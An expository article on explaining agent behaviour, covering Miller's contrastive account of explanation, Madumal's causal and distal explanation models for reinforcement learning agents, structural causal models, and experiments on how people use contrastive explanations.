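# Causal and Distal Explanations of Agent Behaviour: Miller's Contrastive Account and Madumal's Distal Explanation Model

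## Agents, why-questions and causal models

Causal and distal explanations are two ways of answering why an artificial agent did what it did. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. One such agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds a base, raises an army and tries to destroy the opponent. Suppose the agent trains a marine (a basic soldier) and a person watching asks why it didn't build a barracks instead. A causal explanation would be that training a marine gives the agent more units, and its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. A distal explanation gives the same goal and adds that training marines makes it possible to attack, a later action that leads toward the goal.

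Most of the work on this distinction comes from one group at the University of Melbourne. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He argued that AI researchers should build on this work instead of trusting their own sense of what a good explanation is. Prashan Madumal, then a student at Melbourne, worked with Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere to turn parts of that literature into software. They presented the causal system in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), which appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2020. The distal system followed that year in a preprint, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is the source of the two answers about the marine.

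### What the agent learns, and what it doesn't

Both systems explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A robot that fetches coffee is an easier example to follow than a strategy game. The distal preprint also uses this example and credits it to *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995). The robot has to buy coffee and bring it to a user in an office. Six yes/no variables describe the situation: whether the robot is at the office (L), is wet (W), has an umbrella (Umb) or has coffee (C), whether it is raining (Rn), and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot has four actions: go, buy coffee, get umbrella and deliver coffee.

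A state is one complete setting of the six variables, so there are 2⁶ = 64 states. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Dearden and Boutilier's *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013, but dating from 1994) gives rewards and probabilities for an early version of the task. The reward is 1.0 when the user has coffee and the robot is dry, 0.8 when the user has coffee and the robot is wet, 0.2 when the user has no coffee and the robot is dry, and 0 when the user has no coffee and the robot is wet. Actions can fail. If the robot is in the office with coffee and tries to deliver it, the user gets the coffee with probability 0.8, the robot loses it and the user gets none with probability 0.1, and nothing changes with probability 0.1.

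Researchers formalize this as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and $R$ gives the rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

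There are two broad ways to run that search. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based methods as first estimating $T$ and $R$ from data and then planning with the estimate. Model-free methods skip the estimate and learn values or a policy directly, which saves a good deal of memory. For the coffee robot, a full table of $T$ has 64 × 4 × 64 = 16,384 probabilities. Q-learning, a well-known model-free method, needs only 256 numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each number estimates the long-run reward of taking that action in that state.

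A Q-learning agent's stored values are not enough to explain why it chose an action. Suppose the robot is dry and in the office with coffee, the weather is fine, and the user has no coffee yet. A person with the full table can work out that delivering leads to an expected reward of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 at the next step, that leaving leads to 0.2, and that the whole difference comes from the user getting the coffee. A trained Q-learning agent only has a higher number stored for "deliver" than for "go", and the two numbers don't show that delivery needs coffee. Madumal and colleagues make this point about "why not?" questions in particular. To answer one, an explainer has to describe events that did not happen, but a policy supplies only an action for each state, not what the other actions would have led to.

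The distal preprint says that a model-free agent "does not explicitly learn" the transitions and rewards, meaning that its algorithm is not designed to estimate them. A large neural network may still pick up some of the dynamics during training, but there is no separate model that anyone could consult for an answer. Madumal's group therefore built one alongside the agent, called an action influence model, which is a causal model whose arrows are labelled with the agent's actions.

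### The question and its parts

Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which always presupposes something. "Why did the robot go to the office?" presupposes that it went. In "Why P? Because Q", P is the explanandum, the event that needs explaining, and Q is the explanans, the causes cited to explain it. In some why-questions, the questioner also contrasts what happened, called the fact, with an alternative, called the foil.

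"Why" is also ambiguous. It can mean "how come?" or "what for?", as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in a passage Miller discusses. Planets are round because of physics, and their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Both readings make sense for a trained agent. The answer to "How come it trained a marine?" might be a history of how the agent was trained, whereas the answer to "what for?" is a goal. The explanations in the StarCraft example answer "what for?".

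Following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, Miller also ranks questions by the reasoning they require. An explainer can answer "what happened?" by association, inferring unobserved events from observed ones. To answer "how did it happen?", the explainer must simulate interventions to find the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. "Why did it happen?" is the hardest question because the explainer must use a causal model to work out what would have followed if actual events had not occurred.

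### Structural causal models

Miller and Madumal both use the causal model that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl set out in *Causes and Explanations* (2008; journal version 2005). It describes the world with two sets of variables. Exogenous variables ($\mathcal{U}$) get their values from factors outside the model, while endogenous variables ($\mathcal{V}$) get theirs from equations inside it. A structural causal model consists of these two sets, the range of values each variable can take, and an equation $F_X$ for each endogenous variable $X$ that returns the value of $X$ given the values of the other variables.

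In the coffee task, rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does changes the weather. The other five variables are endogenous, since the robot's actions can affect them. (The distal preprint prints the two symbols the wrong way round, with $\mathcal{U}$ for the inside variables and $\mathcal{V}$ for the outside one.) The example needs only one equation:

$$Usr = C \wedge L$$

The user has coffee if the robot has coffee *and* is at the right place. The preprint writes this as a sum, C + L, which gives the wrong result when C and L are replaced with numbers.

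| Robot has coffee (C) | Robot at office (L) | C and L | C + L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the values are summed, the user has coffee even when the robot arrives at the office without any, and when the robot does everything right the result is 2, which a yes/no variable cannot hold.

The corrected equation is still simplified. It describes only the moment of delivery, since in Dearden and Boutilier's version the robot no longer has the coffee once the user does. It also leaves out chance. Structural equations are deterministic, and Halpern and Pearl introduce probability through a distribution over the values of the exogenous variables, so the one-in-five risk of a failed delivery would need its own exogenous variable. By the definition above, C and L also need equations. For this example, we can assume that exogenous variables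 representing the robot's earlier moves set them directly.

The equals sign in a structural equation works like assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. This lets the model handle counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. To evaluate one, we replace the variable's equation with the imagined value, leave everything else unchanged and recompute. Suppose C = 1 and L = 1, so that Usr = 1. If we set C to 0, the equation gives Usr = 0, so without the robot's coffee the user would have had none. If we instead set Usr to 0, as if somebody had knocked the cup over, C stays at 1 because no arrow runs from the user's coffee back to the robot's.

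### Actual causes

A model of this kind contains general knowledge, such as that coffee plus the right location leads to a served user. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event on one particular occasion. Halpern and Pearl's definition has three conditions, which Miller gives informally. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the events and the outcome both really happened;
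2. there are other values for the variables in those events under which the outcome would not have happened;
3. the set is minimal, meaning that it contains nothing irrelevant.

C = 1 is an actual cause of the outcome Usr = 1. Both are true, the user would have no coffee if C were 0, and C = 1 is a single event, so no part of it can be removed. L = 1 is also an actual cause, for the same reasons.

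The distal preprint instead names the pair (C = 1, L = 1) as *the* actual cause, on the ground that both have to be true. The pair meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because C = 1 meets the first two by itself. Miller calls a set like this a "sufficient cause", which is an actual cause without the minimality requirement. In a Halpern and Pearl example with the same structure, a forest burns down only if two arsonists both drop a match. They count each match as a cause, since the forest would not have burned down without it.

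The case is harder if either match alone would have been enough. The forest would still burn if one match were removed, so the plain test of "would it have happened without this?" finds no cause. Halpern and Pearl's full version of the second condition allows the test under a changed background. If the second match had never been lit, the fire would depend on the first, so both matches count as causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the rule so that the background may only keep the values it actually had. Under that version, the two matches together are the cause and each is only a part of it. The meaning of the plus sign in the preprint's equation therefore matters. The preprint explains in words that both conditions must hold, so "+" means "and", and every version of the definition makes C = 1 and L = 1 separate causes.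 If "+" meant "or", as it sometimes does in logic, the pair would be the cause under Halpern's revised definition.

The choice of variables matters as much as the equations. Halpern and Pearl allow only endogenous variables to be causes. Rain is exogenous in the coffee model, so "because it was raining" can never be the actual cause of the robot being wet, even though it sounds like a natural answer. To allow that answer, the modeller has to make rain endogenous. Halpern and Pearl see this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the situation. It also gives the modeller a lot of influence over which explanations are possible.

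An explainer that has found the causes must still choose which ones to give. Madumal and colleagues, following Halpern and Pearl, define an explanation as the causes that the explainee (the person who receives it) does not already know. If the user can see the robot in the office, they already know that L = 1, so the explainer only needs to mention C = 1.

### Task prediction

To evaluate explanations, Madumal's group relied mainly on task prediction, in which a person sees the agent in a new situation and predicts what it will do next. Researchers can also ask people whether they feel they understand the agent, but people may be wrong about that. The group took task prediction from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which recommends it as a quick way to learn about a person's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works.

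The two Melbourne studies used different scoring. In the causal study, participants made predictions for eight clips and earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 of the 16 points. The distal study counted only correct answers, up to four in each of three scenarios. Each question offered three actions plus "I don't know", so a random guess among the actions would be right a third of the time.

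The same term also covers a test without human participants, in which the explanatory model itself predicts the agent's next action and the researchers count how often it is right. Madumal and colleagues reason that a model too inaccurate to predict the agent would be no use to a person either. That seems fair as a minimum requirement, but a high score shows only that the model's predictions match the agent's actions, not that it reaches them in the same way.

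With human participants, counting right and wrong answers is a crude measure. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, point out that scores cluster at the top in easy cases and at the bottom in hard ones, and that the problem at the bottom grows with the number of possible actions. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but on the 36-square game board in their experiment it is right only about 3% of the time. When scores cluster like this, a real benefit from an explanation can be hard to detect. They propose partial credit based on the agent's own ratings of its moves, so that picking its second choice scores higher than picking its worst. The Melbourne studies avoid the worst of this problem because they offered only a few options at a time.

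A deeper problem is that a correct prediction can come from a poor understanding. Someone who has watched the coffee robot hand over a cup every time it reached the office will correctly predict "deliver", but may have no idea what the robot would do if it arrived without coffee. Hoffman and colleagues cite an older study in which operators of a simulated factory process controlled it well despite having limited or even incorrect ideas of how it worked. They advise researchers to collect a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, and to use more than one method. *How to Answer Why* (2020) adds that counting wrong predictions doesn't reveal which mistaken beliefs produced them.

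## Miller's account of contrastive explanation

Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing some of its causes, but rarely all of them. Miller illustrates this with a story that psychologists use about a fatal car crash. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of its causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. Most people explaining the crash would mention only one or two of these causes.

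Much of Miller's survey is about how people get from the 30 causes to the one or two. He draws four findings from the literature, which he believed most AI researchers didn't know about:

1. Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
2. People select explanations. They pick a few causes out of many, and certain biases affect which ones they pick.
3. Causes explain better than probabilities. A statistic won't satisfy someone who asks why, unless a cause for the statistic comes with it.
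4. Explanations are social. They pass knowledge from one person to another, usually in conversation, so the explainer has to think about what the other person already believes.

The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger is an example of selection. People say that the shuttle exploded because of faulty seals, and they leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles have good seals, so the faulty seals are the abnormal condition.

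Miller's claim that probabilities "probably don't matter" is about what to include in an explanation. He also says that truth and likelihood are important. For example, a student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be happy to hear that most students got around 50%. Probability does have some influence on which explanation people accept. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people tended to explain a patient's symptoms with one disease even when a combination of diseases was more likely, but this preference weakened when she gave them the probabilities.

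Miller concludes that extracting a causal chain and displaying it to someone is causal attribution, which is not necessarily an explanation, though the person may be able to work out their own explanation from the chain. He thinks most work on explainable AI had stopped at attribution, which is often the easier part because the program already contains the causes.

In one study in Miller's survey, Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. People understood the recommender most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these explanations took more effort than they seemed worth. Short explanations are easier to absorb, but they can leave people with a poorer understanding.

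### Facts and foils

The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In "Why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil.

Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than Michael opening it". The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is opening the window or turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do any of these. If the foil is Michael opening the door, the answer works only if he wasn't hot too. Being hot may be a real cause in every case, but whether it explains anything depends on the foil.

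A foil is an alternative outcome, such as Elizabeth turning on the air conditioning instead of opening the door. It differs from the counterfactual used to test a cause, which changes the cause. To test whether the heat caused Elizabeth to open the door, we imagine that she had been cool and ask whether she would still have opened it. Some writers use "counterfactual" for both, which makes it hard to tell whether they mean a different cause or a different outcome.

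### The difference condition

Lipton's rule for answering a contrastive question is called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding to it happened in the case of Q.

Miller applies this to an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
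|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture as a fly and someone asks why it didn't choose beetle. The six legs are a cause of the label, since the program would not have chosen "fly" if it had counted seven. But beetles also have six legs, so the legs can't explain the choice between the two. The two differ only in the number of eyes, so the answer is that the animal in the picture has five eyes and a beetle has two.

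The difference condition narrows things down less when the foil is very different from the fact. A spider and a beetle differ in every column except the stinger. In a sample dialogue, Miller has his program explain "spider instead of beetle" by the number of legs alone. That is a sensible answer, but the difference condition gives no reason to choose legs over eyes or wings. Choosing between them requires another criterion, such as how unusual the feature is or what the person already knows. Lipton says that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have largely similar histories.

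The word "corresponding" in Lipton's rule also matters. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, compares the rule with an earlier one by the philosopher David Lewis, which allows citing any event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q. Lewis's example is that he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. Suppose Oxford had invited him as well. Lewis's rule would still allow citing the Monash invitation, since it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, but the invitation would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. Lipton's rule would exclude it because there was a corresponding invitation from Oxford.

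### Miller's structural definition

The 2021 paper turns the difference condition into a formal definition using structural causal models. Miller starts by separating two forms of contrastive question.

A *counterfactual* question has the form "Why P rather than Q?" It concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q could not also have happened. An example is "Why did the agent train a marine rather than build a barracks?"

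A *bi-factual* question has the form "Why P but Q?" It compares two events that happened in different situations, as in "Why did the agent train a marine this time but build a barracks last time?" Miller calls the second event a surrogate rather than a foil because it actually happened, and he takes the term from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. Clinicians in one study asked for such comparisons when they wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that answered such questions.

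For a counterfactual question, let $\varphi$ be the fact and $\psi$ the foil. A contrastive cause is a pair $\langle X = x,\ X = y \rangle$, where $X$ is one or more variables, $x$ is their actual value and $y$ is the value they would have needed. The pair has to meet five conditions:

1. $X = x$ is a partial cause of $\varphi$, meaning that it is all or part of an actual cause.
2. $\psi$ is false.
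3. There is some hypothetical setting of the model in which $X = y$ is a partial cause of $\psi$.
4. The two halves of the pair have no event in common. This is the difference condition.
5. $X$ is as large as possible, so no further variable could join it without breaking one of the other conditions.

"Actual cause" here has the meaning that Halpern gave it in his 2015 revision.

In Miller's worked example, a program labels a picture as a bee, and the question is "Why a bee rather than a fly?" The program outputs "unknown" for any combination of features that isn't in the table, so four wings are an actual cause of "bee": with any other number, the label would have been different. The second condition holds because the label isn't "fly". The third holds because two wings are a cause of "fly" in a situation where the animal has all the features of a fly. The fourth, the difference condition,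 holds because four and two are different values. No other variable can be added to the wings. Legs, eyes and compound eyes are the same for bees and flies, so they fail the difference condition. The stinger does differ, but the wings are already an actual cause by themselves, and a minimal cause can't include extra variables.

The stinger passes the same tests separately, so there are two contrastive causes:

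$$\langle \text{wings} = 4,\ \text{wings} = 2 \rangle \qquad \langle \text{stinger} = \text{yes},\ \text{stinger} = \text{no} \rangle$$

Changing only the stinger or only the number of wings doesn't turn a bee into a fly. If we remove the stinger but leave the four wings, the features match no row of the table and the label is "unknown". If we change both, the label is "fly". Miller proves more generally that if we switch all of the contrastive causes to their foil values, and those values are consistent with each other, the foil occurs instead of the fact.

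The definition for bi-factual questions is simpler because both events happened, so there is no hypothetical setting to search for. Miller gives the example of a planning program with one goal, which it can reach by either of two actions, each with its own precondition. In one situation only the first precondition holds, and the program picks the first action. In another only the second holds, and it picks the second. An explanation of why it acted differently would cite the preconditions but not the goal, since the goal was the same both times.

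A contrastive explanation, like an ordinary explanation in Halpern and Pearl's account, leaves out whatever the person asking already knows. Suppose a spider has lost a leg and the program labels it "unknown". If the person asking can't see how many legs it has, the explanation for why the label is "unknown" rather than "spider" is that it has seven legs and would have needed eight. This is more useful than the cause alone, "seven legs", because it includes what would have changed the label.

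Applying the definition requires a causal model, which is easy to provide for the arthropod program. Having eight legs doesn't make a real animal a spider (its genes do), but the leg count does cause the program's output, so the causal model can follow the program from features to label. For a model-free agent, someone has to build the causal model first.

### Whether every why-question has a foil

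Miller's survey makes a stronger claim than that contrastive questions are common. He writes that people "request only contrastive explanations". The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. People ask why something happened when it surprises them.
2. Someone who is surprised expected something else to happen. What they expected is the foil.
3. An answer helps them only if it cites something that separates what happened from what they expected.
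4. Therefore, every why-question has a foil, even if nobody mentions it, and a good answer depends on what it is.

The Elizabeth example supports the third premise, and so does some experimental evidence. Miller describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some people described pictures of robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained their category membership concentrated on features that set one category apart from another. This suggests that people look for contrasts without being told to, although a task about categories always has an obvious foil, the other category.

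The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about a longer fact. Lipton replies that the longer question takes more knowledge to answer. If we know only that the animal in the picture has four wings, we can't give all the causes of the label "bee", but we can explain why it's a bee rather than a fly. Lipton adds that explaining P rather than Q amounts to explaining P on the assumption that one of the two had to happen. This seems right, and it also explains why contrastive answers can be short, because the questioner has already ruled out other animals, such as spiders and beetles.

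The more serious objection is to the first premise, and it comes from Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. They distinguish four types of explanatory question:

- Plain fact: why does this object have property P?
- P-contrast: why does it have property P rather than property Q?
- O-contrast: why does this object have property P, while that one has property Q?
- T-contrast: why does it have property P now, but had property Q earlier?

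Miller's counterfactual questions cover the P-contrast, and his bi-factual questions cover the O-contrast and T-contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber say the remaining type, plain-fact questions, has no hidden foil. In their view, people ask these out of curiosity, to find out how a fact fits into the world, and the right answer is an unbroken causal chain. Someone who has never seen StarCraft II and asks "Why is it training a marine?" may not know of anything else the agent could do, such as building a barracks, to contrast with training a marine.

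Defenders of the universal claim can reply that the foil is then "not P", as in "Why did the agent train a marine rather than not train one?" Lipton shows that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" requires all the causes of P, since every one of them separates a world with P from a world without it. This reply therefore keeps the claim but loses the shorter answers that made contrastive explanation attractive. Hilton instead reads the question as "Why P rather than the normal case?" Miller's example is a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma, which could compare a patient with a stereotypical healthy person. That gives a shorter answer, but the explainer chose the foil, so the answer may not be what the person wanted to know.

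Van Bouwel and Weber seem to have the stronger argument. Miller lists curiosity as a main reason people ask for explanations, along with cases such as a teacher testing a student, where nobody needs to be surprised. The argument from surprise applies only to people who are surprised. They are probably most of those who question an AI system's decision, but an explainer also needs to be able to answer why-questions from people who aren't surprised.

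### Guessing an unstated foil

Even when there is a foil, people often don't say what it is. In a well-known story, a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The reporter wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people fill in the missing foil. They wrote 15 short stories, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked which of three contrasts the questioner meant. Three other groups, of about 50 people each, saw the same stories. The first judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second picked the alternative closest to what she did, and the third picked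 what could have happened instead.

The answers about what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil (0.82), followed by those about closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). The second premise above therefore needs a small change. People seem to work out the foil again once they know what happened, rather than taking it directly from what the questioner would have predicted beforehand. For example, learning that Sally got up to do something about the heat makes it more natural to ask why *she* didn't turn on the air conditioning.

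There are a few reasons to interpret the 0.82 correlation cautiously. "What could have happened instead?" is close to asking for a foil, so a high correlation isn't very surprising. The experiment also had no real questioner, so it measured whether readers agreed with each other, not whether they were right. Finally, readers couldn't answer that the question had no foil because every option was a contrast. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute with Van Bouwel and Weber.

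Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, all now well behind the best available. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5, and random guessing would get about 5. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people who ask chatbots why-questions to state the foil.

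If the foil stays unstated, an explainer can also try to cover all the likely ones. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for belief-desire-intention agents, which choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get it from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from a colleague's office if she is in, or from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that the colleague was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Answering "Why did you get your own card instead of someone else's?" takes only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

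When the questioner gives no foil, Winikoff's method finds every action that could have replaced the actual one, works out the contrastive answer for each, and combines them. In the coffee example, the possible foils include going to the shop, and under his rules the combined answer again contains all six parts. This is a small-scale version of Lipton's problem, since an explainer gets closer to listing every cause when it can rule out fewer foils.

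### Experiments with contrastive explanations

Winikoff also tested whether contrastive explanations are better for the people who receive them. On 1,000 randomly generated agents, contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and their typical length stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts. He then showed participants a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each, with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or none, and analysed 104 responses.

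People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But when participants compared the two types side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation.

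In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation took tossing the pancake as the foil. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that is true of both methods. A participant who was wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all got an answer to a different question, much like Sutton's reporter. Winikoff offers this only as a plausible reading of the result, but the theory would predict it.

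Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, ran a larger experiment that measured learning instead of trust. Their 628 participants chose the best exercise for fictional people. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, an AI system suggests pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose resistance training, and that pilates is better for flexibility. The researchers got the foil, resistance training, from a model they had trained on other people's choices. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone.

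| Condition | Score afterwards, adjusted for starting score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice as foil | 0.43 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 |

The difference between 0.47 and 0.39 is statistically significant, so contrastive explanations with a predicted foil taught people more than ordinary ones. It's less clear that the choice of foil caused the improvement. The predicted foil did only slightly better than a random one, and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If a foil helps by addressing what the person was thinking, their own choice should have worked best, but it did not significantly beat the ordinary explanation. The random foil may have done well because a random exercise was often a reasonable suggestion anyway. Using participants'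 own choices may have helped less because those who had already agreed with the AI had no foil, so they got the ordinary explanation.

The experiment did not include a task prediction test, so it shows that participants got better at choosing exercises, not at predicting the AI.

Contrastive explanations did not make people less likely to follow bad advice. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice 58% of the time, whether they had the ordinary explanation or the contrastive one with a predicted foil. In those cases the foil was also wrong, and worse than the AI's answer, so the comparison made the AI's mistake look good.

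### Miller's turn to evaluative AI

By then Miller had come to doubt "recommendation-driven" decision support, in which a system gives people a recommendation and then explains it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed replacing it with "hypothesis-driven" decision support, which he calls evaluative AI. An evaluative system gives evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the decision to the person.

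*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for pictures of skin lesions. The user picks a possible diagnosis, and the tool shows which features of the picture support it and which count against it, instead of giving a diagnosis itself. The reasoning is that recommendations take control away from people, who then either distrust the system or rely on it too much.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*, comparing hypothesis-driven support with a recommendation and with an explanation that gave no recommendation. People made more accurate decisions with hypothesis-driven support and relied less on the AI. They were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to ignore the AI when they should have listened to it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), which compares evaluative AI with recommendations in a clinical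 setting, notes that evaluative AI demands more thought and that some decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Evaluative AI suits high-stakes decisions where there is time to think.

Miller's 2023 paper lists contrastive explanation among the tools that an evaluative system can use to produce evidence, so it doesn't reject his earlier work, despite its title. The hypothesis that a person brings to an evaluative system is also much like a foil, because it identifies the alternative the person has in mind. The difference is that the person states the hypothesis openly, so nobody has to guess it.

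Miller also accepts that explainable AI has uses outside decision support, and that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. A game-playing agent is one case that evaluative AI doesn't cover. By the time someone asks why it trained a marine, the agent has already acted, so the person has no decision left to make. They want to know why the agent did one thing and not another, the kind of question Madumal's group built their systems to answer.

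## The two meanings of "distal": an earlier cause and a later action

Anyone who explains an agent's action also has to decide how far along the chain of events to go. A StarCraft II agent can train marines because it has a barracks, and it could build the barracks because it had a supply depot. Training marines then makes an attack possible. In psychology, "distal" describes causes further back in such a chain. Madumal's group borrowed the word for an action further ahead.

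### Five types of causal chain

Miller describes a causal chain as a path of causes between events, in which each cause must happen before its effect. The event closest to the outcome is the proximal cause, and events further back are distal causes. The chain leading to a ball's last bounce goes back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why the ball stops.

Miller takes five types of chain from the psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Ben Slugoski:

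| Type | How the events relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A and B together cause C, in either order | Two people win a game if both their coins land on heads, and it doesn't matter who flips first |
| Coincidental | A causes B this time, but not in general | Someone smokes a cigarette and it sets the house on fire |
| Unfolding | A causes B and B causes C, as they normally do | Flipping a switch sends current to a lamp, and the current lights it |
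| Opportunity | A enables B, and B causes C | Installing a switch enables someone to flip it, and flipping it turns on the light |
| Pre-emptive | One event causes C before another event can | A man presses the remote to unlock his car, but his wife has already unlocked it with the key |

Madumal's group built on the opportunity chain. The coffee robot's task is another such chain, in which buying coffee enables the robot to deliver it, and delivering it causes the user to have coffee.

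Chomos (2018), in *Hierarchical causal chaining*, a dissertation on how people assign blame, explains the difference between enabling and causing in terms of necessity and sufficiency. If A enables B, then A is necessary for B. If A causes B, then A is sufficient for B. The robot can't deliver coffee that it hasn't bought, but buying coffee doesn't make it deliver any, since it could go somewhere else instead. Delivering the coffee is enough for the user to have it, at least when nothing goes wrong. (When Chomos describes opportunity chains, she swaps the two terms and calls A sufficient for B and B necessary for C, which contradicts her own definitions.)

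Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause doesn't distinguish enabling from causing. It counts both buying and delivering the coffee as causes, because the user would have no coffee if either step were missing. A program that uses this definition needs some other way to identify opportunity chains. The distinction also affects prediction, because people who see A can expect B if they know that A causes B, but not if they know only that A enables it.

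### How people choose between near and remote causes

In several experiments in Miller's survey, participants imagined that an outcome hadn't happened, and researchers looked at which event they changed to undo it. People tend to undo recent events more readily than earlier ones. In a study by Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram, participants played a teacher choosing exam questions. Some learned that the students had already studied, and others that the students hadn't started. Those whose students had already studied chose easier questions. For them, the teacher's choice was the later event, and they seem to have expected more blame for a hard exam.

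Recency matters less when one of the events is somebody's choice. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr. Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife dying. Four things delay him, including heavy traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the order of events. In a second experiment, participants were less likely to undo a stop that something like an asthma attack had forced on him.

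Unusual events also attract attention. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave readers one of two versions of the car crash story that Hilton later turned into a diagram. In one, the driver who died had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work a little early. When readers completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to change whichever detail was unusual. Readers who took the side of the other driver's family more often changed something the other driver had done.

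These results are only indirect evidence about explanations, because imagining an event undone isn't the same as giving it as an explanation. Hilton, McClure and Slugoski's work on opportunity chains is more direct, because they asked people to rate explanations. In one of their chains, ice on a road causes an accident. In different versions, the water that froze came from someone who deliberately sprayed the road, someone who spilled it by accident, or a storm. Participants rated deliberate acts as the best explanations, then accidental acts, then natural events. When the near and remote events were of the same type, such as two natural events, people showed little preference for either.

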